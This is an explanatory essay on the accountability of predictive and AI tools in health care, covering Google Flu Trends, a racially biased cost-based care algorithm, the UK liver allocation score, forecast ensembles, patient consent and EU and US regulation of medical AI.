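In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and coauthors, showed that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. Their average error was 0.49 percentage points, while a simple projection from the CDC's own delayed figures had an average error of 0.31. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data contained useful information.

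Google's engineers had chosen the search terms by searching 50 million candidates for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by luck. If one unrelated term in a million fitted the CDC's figures well, there would be 50 such terms, more than the roughly 45 the system used. The engineers removed some obvious coincidences, such as searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport. But the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

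Google revised the system in 2009, and nobody outside the company could establish why the new version overestimated flu. Google never documented the search terms it used, and the few examples it released seem to have been misleading. Lazer and coauthors suspect that changes to the search engine caused the errors. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments rose and fell closely with the system's errors, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

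Anyone could find the errors by comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures, but secrecy made the errors harder to explain and correct. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that these problems are not inherent to big data.

### A care programme that used cost to measure need

American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They often use commercial software to choose these patients, and by industry estimates such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

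The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than White patients with the same score.

The software did not use race as an input. The bias arose because its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' need for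 care relative to that of White patients.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real model could match that simulation, because it used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

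| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though all three models performed reasonably well on each measure.

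The hospital asked doctors to consider patients with scores in the top 45% for the programme, which gave them a chance to correct the bias, but their decisions made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

A post hoc explanation probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart would have shown that earlier bills and diagnoses raised a patient's score, which sounds reasonable. Changing the patient's race in a counterfactual would not have changed the score. The researchers found the bias because they had the software's inputs, outputs and training target, along with records of what later happened to patients. Outsiders rarely get such information for a commercial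 product.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of predicted health and cost, without making the model any easier to read, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### The UK's liver score

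Since March 2018, a national scheme has offered many of the livers donated in the UK using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score, which combines seven facts about the donor with 21 about each possible recipient. It predicts how long the patient would live with this liver and without a transplant, and subtracts the second figure from the first. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the liver is offered first to the person on the waiting list with the highest score for it.

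The UK's formula for allocating donor livers consists of regression models whose weights people can read, and a research team has built a web calculator for it. But in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that adding liver cancer to a simulated patient's record lowered the chance of an offer, because the formula then predicted longer survival without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

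Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest a reason in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different data, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The mistake became visible only when someone compared the two models' outputs for the same patient, whereas the asthma rule in the pneumonia project was visible as a single term. Merry and colleagues' test of interpretability would have made such a comparison necessary, because it requires claims about how a model's parts combine.

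A 2022 revision dealt with the cancer problem. The other disputed result, which concerns age, arises because the formula counts only the first five years after the decision. Data on longer survival were not readily available. This limit can reverse the order of two patients, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
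| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 15 years |
| Full gain | 37 years | 14 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

A 2024 study that Narayanan and colleagues cite found this pattern using records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. The formula predicted that patients aged 60 or over would typically survive 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions were almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because neither prediction could exceed five years. The older patients' median score was therefore 1,317, nearly twice the younger patients' 706, although standard measures showed no difference in the severity of their liver disease.

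A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It needed only a description of what the formula would predict, not the formula's weights. Individual patients had more trouble. Narayanan and colleagues recount a *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who found out about the score by accident. Health officials repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She learned how it treated younger people by using the web calculator.

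A liver specialist claimed in the newspaper that people under 45 cannot score high enough to get priority. The transplant service disputes this, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. One of those routes is for livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which still go to transplant centres rather than named patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The figures disprove the claim that no one under 45 can score high enough, but they do not show whether younger people got a fair share, which would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

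The scheme also has results in its favour. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the scheme's first two years, fewer people died on the waiting list and patients survived longer after joining it. Some of the improvement may have come from sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time. A scheme can save lives overall and still undervalue what some patients stand to gain. Responding to a review of the scheme, PSC Support asked in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) for more weight on years gained beyond the five-year limit, now that longer-term data exist.

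Better data would not settle how much priority a younger patient should have. Narayanan and colleagues object that a formula of this kind assumes, without wide public debate, that the best use of a liver is the one that adds the most years of life. Some people would also consider how long a patient has been ill, or whether the illness was avoidable. Explaining the formula helps the public see its assumption, but people still have to decide whether they agree with it.

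### Why forecasters combine many models

An agency that relies on one forecasting model has no protection if the model goes wrong, as Google's did. The CDC therefore works with forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many research groups each week and combine them into an ensemble. The models range from simple statistical trends to neural networks and hybrid epidemic models.

Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. Suppose one model predicts 900 hospital admissions, another predicts 1,300, and the true number turns out to be 1,000. Their average, 1,100, is off by 100. For squared errors, the relationship is exact:

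error of the average = average error − spread of the forecasts.

In this example the formula gives 10,000 = 50,000 − 40,000, where the spread (40,000) is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. The combined forecast can therefore never be worse than its members are on average, but it need not beat the best one, and here it only matches the first model. Hubs often use the median instead of the mean so that one extreme forecast cannot shift the result much, though the formula does not strictly apply to medians.

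Hubs also ask each group how uncertain it is. They score a range from l to u, meant to contain the true value y with probability 1 − α, as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. If the true value is 1,300, an 80% range of 800 to 1,200 scores 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400, while a wider range of 600 to 1,400 scores 800. The weighted interval score, the usual measure, combines such scores for several ranges with the error of the middle forecast.

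On this measure, ensembles have been dependable but not always the best. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Only about two-thirds of the 27 individual models assessed beat a baseline that carried the latest figures forward. For flu admissions, Mathis and coauthors reported in 2024 that the ensemble ranked second in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. An agency could have done better by using the top model each season, but only if it had known in advance which model that would be.

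Google researchers had a language-model system write and test forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 of these programs beat the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble at predicting hospital admissions. The researchers tested the programs on past data, which is easier than forecasting live. But if such results hold up, agencies will have to decide how much accuracy justifies relying on programs that no epidemiologist designed.

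Ensemble forecasts do worst when officials most need a warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) found that ranges meant to contain the true number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. Most of the models had learned from the same recent case counts, so many of them probably missed the turning points together. Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that they all share.

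An ensemble also provides little information about causes. Suppose its median shows admissions falling by 20%. Some member models may predict this because people are avoiding each other, and others because most people are now immune. Lifting restrictions could reverse the fall in the first case but might make little difference in the second. The median does not include these reasons, and although officials can read the individual models' assumptions, a good score does not prove that those assumptions are correct.

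Scenario hubs come closer to answering such questions. They ask every modelling group to project the epidemic under the same stated assumptions, such as high or low uptake of a booster vaccine, so officials can compare the results. Howerton and coauthors evaluated the American COVID-19 scenario hub in 2023 and found that its scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before new variants made their assumptions wrong. Each group's estimate of the booster's effect still depends on what that group assumed about the booster.

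### Predicting illness and preventing it

Broadbent and Grote use a barometer to illustrate the difference between prediction and intervention. Its needle helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle does not improve the weather. A health agency makes the same mistake if it tries to change a feature just because it predicts illness.

Suppose a city of 100,000 people has a flu vaccine that halves everyone's risk of going to hospital. Frail people are at much higher risk, and doctors have persuaded most of them to have the vaccine.

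| | People | Vaccinated | Admitted, if vaccinated | Admitted, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10,000 | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Others | 90,000 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Of the 26,000 vaccinated people, 196 go to hospital, or 0.75%. Of the 74,000 unvaccinated people, 368 do, or 0.50%. If the city's records do not show who is frail, a model trained on them will correctly predict that vaccinated people are more likely to be admitted. SHAP may then show vaccination as raising the predicted risk, which would accurately describe the model.

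The model would still be useful for deciding how many beds to prepare. But an official who read the chart as advice might stop the vaccinations, and admissions would then rise from 564 to 760. Vaccinating everyone would reduce them to 380. Neither figure appears in the model or its explanation, because both depend on the vaccine's effect. The model has learned only which people tend to have been vaccinated.

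A model can also identify the people at highest risk without identifying those a programme would help most. If home visits lower the risk of admission from 10% to 9% in one district and from 6% to 3% in another, visiting 1,000 people would prevent 10 admissions in the first district and 30 in the second. An agency that ranked districts by risk would send the visits to the first. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care programmes generally rely on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, an assumption that turns a hard causal problem into an easier prediction problem.

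Broadbent and Grote think some epidemiologists go too far in concluding that agencies should use machine learning only within a formal causal analysis. They discuss a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its developers did not claim to have found causes, but they expected its warnings to help doctors act earlier. A model like that might improve care before anyone can explain why, and a rule against it would prevent researchers from finding out whether it does. Broadbent and Grote still recommend caution, and acknowledge that they knew of no comparable application to a classic public-health problem.

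Their argument is a good reason to let researchers explore such models, but a weaker reason for an agency to act on their output. The agency can test the action directly. If it visits people in a randomly chosen half of the districts and compares admissions there with those in the other half, it will learn whether the visits work, even if the model that suggested them remains a black box.

### What an agency needs to know

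An agency deciding whether to use a model needs different information from a doctor with one patient. A heat map or SHAP chart for each person would take too long to read and would not have revealed the main faults in the American care software or the liver score. The agency should first ask exactly what the model predicts and how that differs from the programme's aim. A description of what the model predicts, such as "cost next year" or "survival, up to five years", is short enough to print on the first page of a public notice.

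It also needs to know where the data come from, who is missing from them, and what could change them. A model based on internet searches depends on a search engine that its owner keeps changing. One based on hospital bills has little information about people who cannot get to a hospital. Someone should compare the model with a simple alternative, as Lazer and coauthors did, and keep doing so after the model is introduced.

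Evaluators must calculate error rates separately for each group, using the outcome that matters. Suppose 1,000 people in one group need extra care and the programme selects 400 of them, while in another group 500 need it and the programme selects 100. The programme misses 60% of the people who need care in the first group and 80% in the second. Comparing predicted with actual costs might not reveal this difference at all. A model usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the agency has to choose which errors to equalise and defend that choice in public.

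Evaluators should also run invented cases through the whole system, changing one fact at a time. Attia and colleagues found the cancer problem this way, and the method works on a secret formula as well as a published one. To evaluate outcomes, independent researchers need secure access to real records. Finally, the agency should state why it expects its action to help the people the model selects, and what evidence supports that.

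Whatever the law requires, an individual explanation is still useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, as Meredith did. A calculator that shows how a score would change with age or diagnosis may help that person more than a list of weights.

### Places with few ways to check

Many health services cannot easily carry out these checks. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, cite a review in which every study evaluating AI in clinical settings came from a high-income country. A tool tested only in such countries may rely on tests, equipment or records that a rural clinic elsewhere lacks. Its output may also be useless in practice. In their example, a system that helps decide which stroke patients should travel by air ambulance has little value in a region without emergency helicopters.

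Susanto and colleagues argue that explanations matter more where resources are scarce, because doctors there often can't order another test or ask a specialist. These doctors do need more support, but an explanation may be a poor substitute for the missing test. In Jabbour's study, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, and a health worker with less specialist support might find it even harder to spot a misleading one. Where a short score performs nearly as well as a black box, the score seems the better choice, since local staff can check it themselves.

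A small random check can also help show how many cases a model misses. Suppose a district uses a model to choose who gets tested for tuberculosis. It could randomly choose 300 people whom the model did not select and send their samples to a reference laboratory. If 1% of the unselected people had the disease, the chance of finding no cases among the 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 1%, if the laboratory test rarely misses a case. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean 500 missed cases among 100,000 unselected people, so the district would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. It should also take separate samples from remote villages and other groups that the model's developers may have overlooked.

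## What patients are owed and what the law requires

A patient may be entitled to an explanation even if it doesn't make the doctor more accurate. Sarah Meredith wanted to know how the liver score treated younger people because it affected her chance of a transplant. European law gives people a limited right to answers to such questions, while the main American rules focus on what doctors can check. Ethicists disagree about whether patients or doctors need to know how a model works.

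### Consent

Patients can properly consent to a treatment only if they understand the facts that matter to the decision. Wadden and Holm both use the argument from consent, in which these facts include the reasons for recommending one treatment over another. If the recommendation comes from an opaque model, the doctor can't give those reasons, so the patient's consent is not properly informed.

The usual reply is that consent has never required so much. Under a UK Supreme Court ruling of 2015, doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. They must also discuss reasonable alternatives, but the ruling does not require them to know how a treatment works. Da Silva (2023) says in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that many countries have similar rules, which allow doctors to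 prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. On this view, the woman with pneumonia needs to know what intensive care involves, what could happen to her on an ordinary ward, and how accurate the image network has been for patients like her. Da Silva thinks doctors should probably also tell patients that a tool is opaque and mention any odd results from audits.

This reply is convincing about mechanisms, but a model that recommends treatments also ranks outcomes. Suppose it recommends an operation because patients live six years on average afterwards, compared with five on drugs. If one in five patients has lasting trouble speaking after the operation, a singer might prefer the drugs. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall warned in 2019 that such models could impose one set of priorities on everyone. The singer needs to know that the model counts only years of life, and a hospital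 could explain this in one sentence whether the model was a black box or a point score.

Patients who can see a model's inputs may also be able to correct them. If the woman's record lists a stroke she never had, she could point this out, even if nobody could say how much the stroke had changed her estimate. Consent is therefore a good reason to disclose a model's aim, inputs and reliability, but it does little to justify forbidding black boxes.

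### Answering a patient's questions

Doctors owe patients more than the minimum for valid consent. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, patients have a right to ask about their condition and treatment and to have their questions answered. A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis may give worse care even when the diagnosis is right. A patient who doubts a frightening diagnosis may refuse treatment, and one who doesn't know why a doctor chose a drug may stop taking it when the side effects begin. Answering patients' questions also shows them respect.

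People who object to black boxes on these grounds can still accept their use when the doctor can independently confirm the model's suggestion, as a writer can with a spellchecker. They can also accept it for patients who are so ill that they have little to lose and who agree to try the model.

They reject London's comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium can look up the trials and judge whether the patient resembles the participants. With a black box, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. But a good validation study also describes its patients and reports how well the model did for them, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

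A doctor can often answer a patient's questions without explaining the model. If the woman asks why she is so ill, her doctor can show her the fluid on the X-ray. The doctor can tell her much less if the model's 28% figure depends on a sign that no radiologist has named.

### Justifying a model to the public

Black boxes also face a political objection. Under the idea of public reason, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, people who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons those others could accept. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that the law should therefore require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure accepts that human minds are opaque too. But courts, appeals and official reviews provide public reasons for human decisions, and Maclure sees no equivalent for black boxes.

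Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions and that they can also assess AI. Before a tool reaches patients, it may be subject to clinical trials, ethics boards, a regulator's safety review, a public insurer's assessment of its costs and benefits, and professional guidelines. These can provide reasons for using the tool without anyone explaining its calculations. Black boxes can meet the standard of public reason if it requires only reasons of this kind. Requiring someone to know how a model reached each output would hold AI to a stricter standard than drugs.

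Da Silva extends this to rationing, using Norman Daniels and James Sabin's standard. Decisions must be public, rest on relevant reasons and be open to appeal, and regulation must guarantee all of this. Da Silva thinks a black box can meet these conditions, but the right to appeal looks hard to satisfy. Suppose a model ranks a patient 40th for 30 places. To dispute the decision, she needs to know why she ranked below the person in 30th place, and evidence that the model works well on average doesn't explain that. This supports the exception that Babic and colleagues make for scarce resources.

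The defence also depends on the quality of the reviews. Da Silva mainly defends lower-risk tools that have passed rigorous tests, and calls for higher standards of evidence and regular outside audits. If a tool kept passing such tests but SHAP produced odd explanations for its outputs, he would investigate further and leave it on the market. That seems reasonable when the tests are as varied as he assumes, but a tool that relies on a chest-tube shortcut like the one Zech and colleagues describe could pass weaker tests.

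### What patients want to know

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current explanation methods often fail to answer patients' questions. They use the philosopher John Passmore's idea that a good explanation supplies the particular knowledge a person lacks. Someone who asks why Jones died learns nothing from hearing that all men are mortal. Similarly, a patient who asks why her ultrasound needed a contrast agent may hear how the agent reflects sound waves, when she wanted to know whether her doctors suspected cancer.

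They discuss three likely reasons for a patient to ask about a diagnosis. The table applies them to the woman with pneumonia.

| Reason for asking | Possible question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How sure are you that I need intensive care? | The model's accuracy, and why the doctor relied on it |
| Surprise | My neighbour had the same symptoms and went home. Why can't I? | A comparison that shows why going home is unsafe for her |
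| Suspicion | Does this work for people like me, and who profits from it? | Results for different groups, and the developer's interests |

A feature attribution might help answer the question about her neighbour, but it doesn't show who built the model or why the doctor accepted its output. Patients also tend to get an explanation that the software has simplified and the doctor has simplified again.

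LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all explain individual outputs, so Ploug and Holm overstate their case when they say that most current methods explain only how a model classifies patients in general. Their main point still holds, because most of the answers in the table come from outside the model.

A patient who distrusts a result may want to contest it as well as understand it. Ploug and Holm argued in a 2020 paper that to do so, patients need information about the data a system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and staff divide the work. They also think patients may sometimes need a right to a second opinion. For the woman with pneumonia, this could come from a doctor who had not seen the 28% figure and so could not be influenced by it.

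None of this requires an interpretable model, but one would make some challenges easier. If the point score gave the woman a point for new confusion, her daughter could explain that her mother had answered strangely because she wasn't wearing her hearing aids. The doctor could then remove the point and read the new risk from the table. With the image network, the family would not know what to dispute.

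### Whether the public prefers accuracy

Researchers have asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanation, and the results seem to conflict. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent several days on the question. Sabine van der Veer and coauthors reported in 2021 that the jurors favoured accuracy when AI diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

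Anne-Marie Nussberger and coauthors found something similar in seven studies with 2,475 participants, published in 2022. People wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce, but in those situations they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both. This is some evidence against the exception for scarce resources, though people who imagine needing a kidney may answer differently from people who have just been refused one.

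Explanations carried more weight in a Danish survey by Ploug, Holm and coauthors, published in 2021. In it, 1,027 adults chose between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in six ways. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, the level of explanation for 27.3%, and testing for discrimination for 14.8%. The other three features, including accuracy, together accounted for about 11%. But these weights depend on the options offered. If the systems differ little in accuracy, it will seem unimportant however much people care about it.

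These surveys are also several years old, and most respondents had little experience of AI when they answered. A hospital should not assume that its patients face the same choice, since interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data.

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) tested whether explanations help people without medical training. They recruited 4,302 people online to judge whether excerpts from radiology reports described normal or abnormal findings. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and others saw a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, particularly when the AI was confident or the participant was not. They also helped people correct a mistaken first impression, even when the AI was wrong. The participants were not reading their own reports,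 so patients waiting for a cancer result might react differently.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess under device law. Most diagnostic software requires such an assessment.

Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to lack that ability. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly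 and overrule it. A well-documented black box could probably meet both articles, though much depends on how courts define "interpret".

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising device law so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

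Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not diagnostic devices in general. The woman with pneumonia could ask about a triage system that gave her low priority, but probably not about the network that read her X-ray.

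An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

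A counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed might therefore comply, even for a black box. But the Court's reference to what was "actually applied" implies that an explanation must be faithful as well as clear, so a merely plausible heat map should not qualify.

The right may seldom apply in hospitals, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose staff almost always followed a model's ranking might therefore have to explain the ranking. Both cases were about credit, so courts would still have to decide how the reasoning applies to medicine.

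### The United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other things, be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Hospitals may still use a model that is too opaque to meet this condition, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

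The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the test. This non-binding guidance recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and report the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also flag relevant information such as missing or unexpected data. These recommendations also cover complex and proprietary software.

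In one example in the FDA's guidance, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails the test because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced each recommendation. The FDA therefore expects some account of individual outputs. A SHAP chart might provide one, but the guidance describes no way to check whether such a chart accurately reflects how the program produced its recommendation. If it did not, the doctor would be reviewing the wrong basis for the recommendation.

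Software is not exempt from device rules just because doctors can follow its reasoning. Software that analyses medical images is a device, so the image network would be one even if a radiologist could follow every step. The FDA also treats sepsis alarms as devices because it considers doctors unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it remains uncertain which decisions count as time-critical. A software version of the five-item pneumonia score might count as a device because the doctor has to choose a ward quickly, even though anyone can check its arithmetic.

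A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC (2024), introduced it as part of its certification programme for record systems. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals. Developers who supplied predictive tools with these systems had to provide detailed information about each tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) says the agency called this information a "model card". The card described the tool as a whole and did not have to explain a patient's score.

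ONC is now withdrawing this requirement. When it proposed the change in December 2025, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the model-card requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that follow on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law.

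The people most likely to use the cards are those who decide whether to buy or test a model, though ONC's doubts about the cards' benefit are reasonable if few clinicians read them. At Michigan, knowing that antibiotic orders were an input helped researchers work out why the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts came too late. Small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones, which may be able to demand such information in their contracts.

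These European and American rules require documents, performance data and human oversight, and in some cases reasons that a post hoc explanation might supply. None of them requires an interpretable model, or even adopts Rudin's proposal that organisations be made to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

### Liability

Opacity can make it hard to prove who caused an injury. Suppose the woman's doctor sends her home because a model wrongly rates her risk as low, and she collapses that night. The developer may have used poor data, the hospital may have used the model on patients unlike those it was tested on, or the doctor may have ignored obvious symptoms. If nobody can work out why the model rated her risk as low, she may struggle to prove her case against any of them.

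The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut the presumption, but this will be difficult if its engineers can't say why the model failed. The directive may therefore do more than the AI Act to encourage developers to build models they can explain. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people bring claims based on fault.

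Claims against doctors and hospitals may depend more on how they used a model than on whether they understood it. Da Silva argues that doctors and hospitals should be liable for using a tool on groups for whom nobody has validated it, whether or not anyone knows how it works. He also cites a proposal by Nicholson Price and coauthors that they should have to assess a developer's quality and make sure the tool has been externally validated. By that standard, a doctor who used the image network on a child could be at fault if its developers had tested it only on adults, even if the heat map looked sensible.
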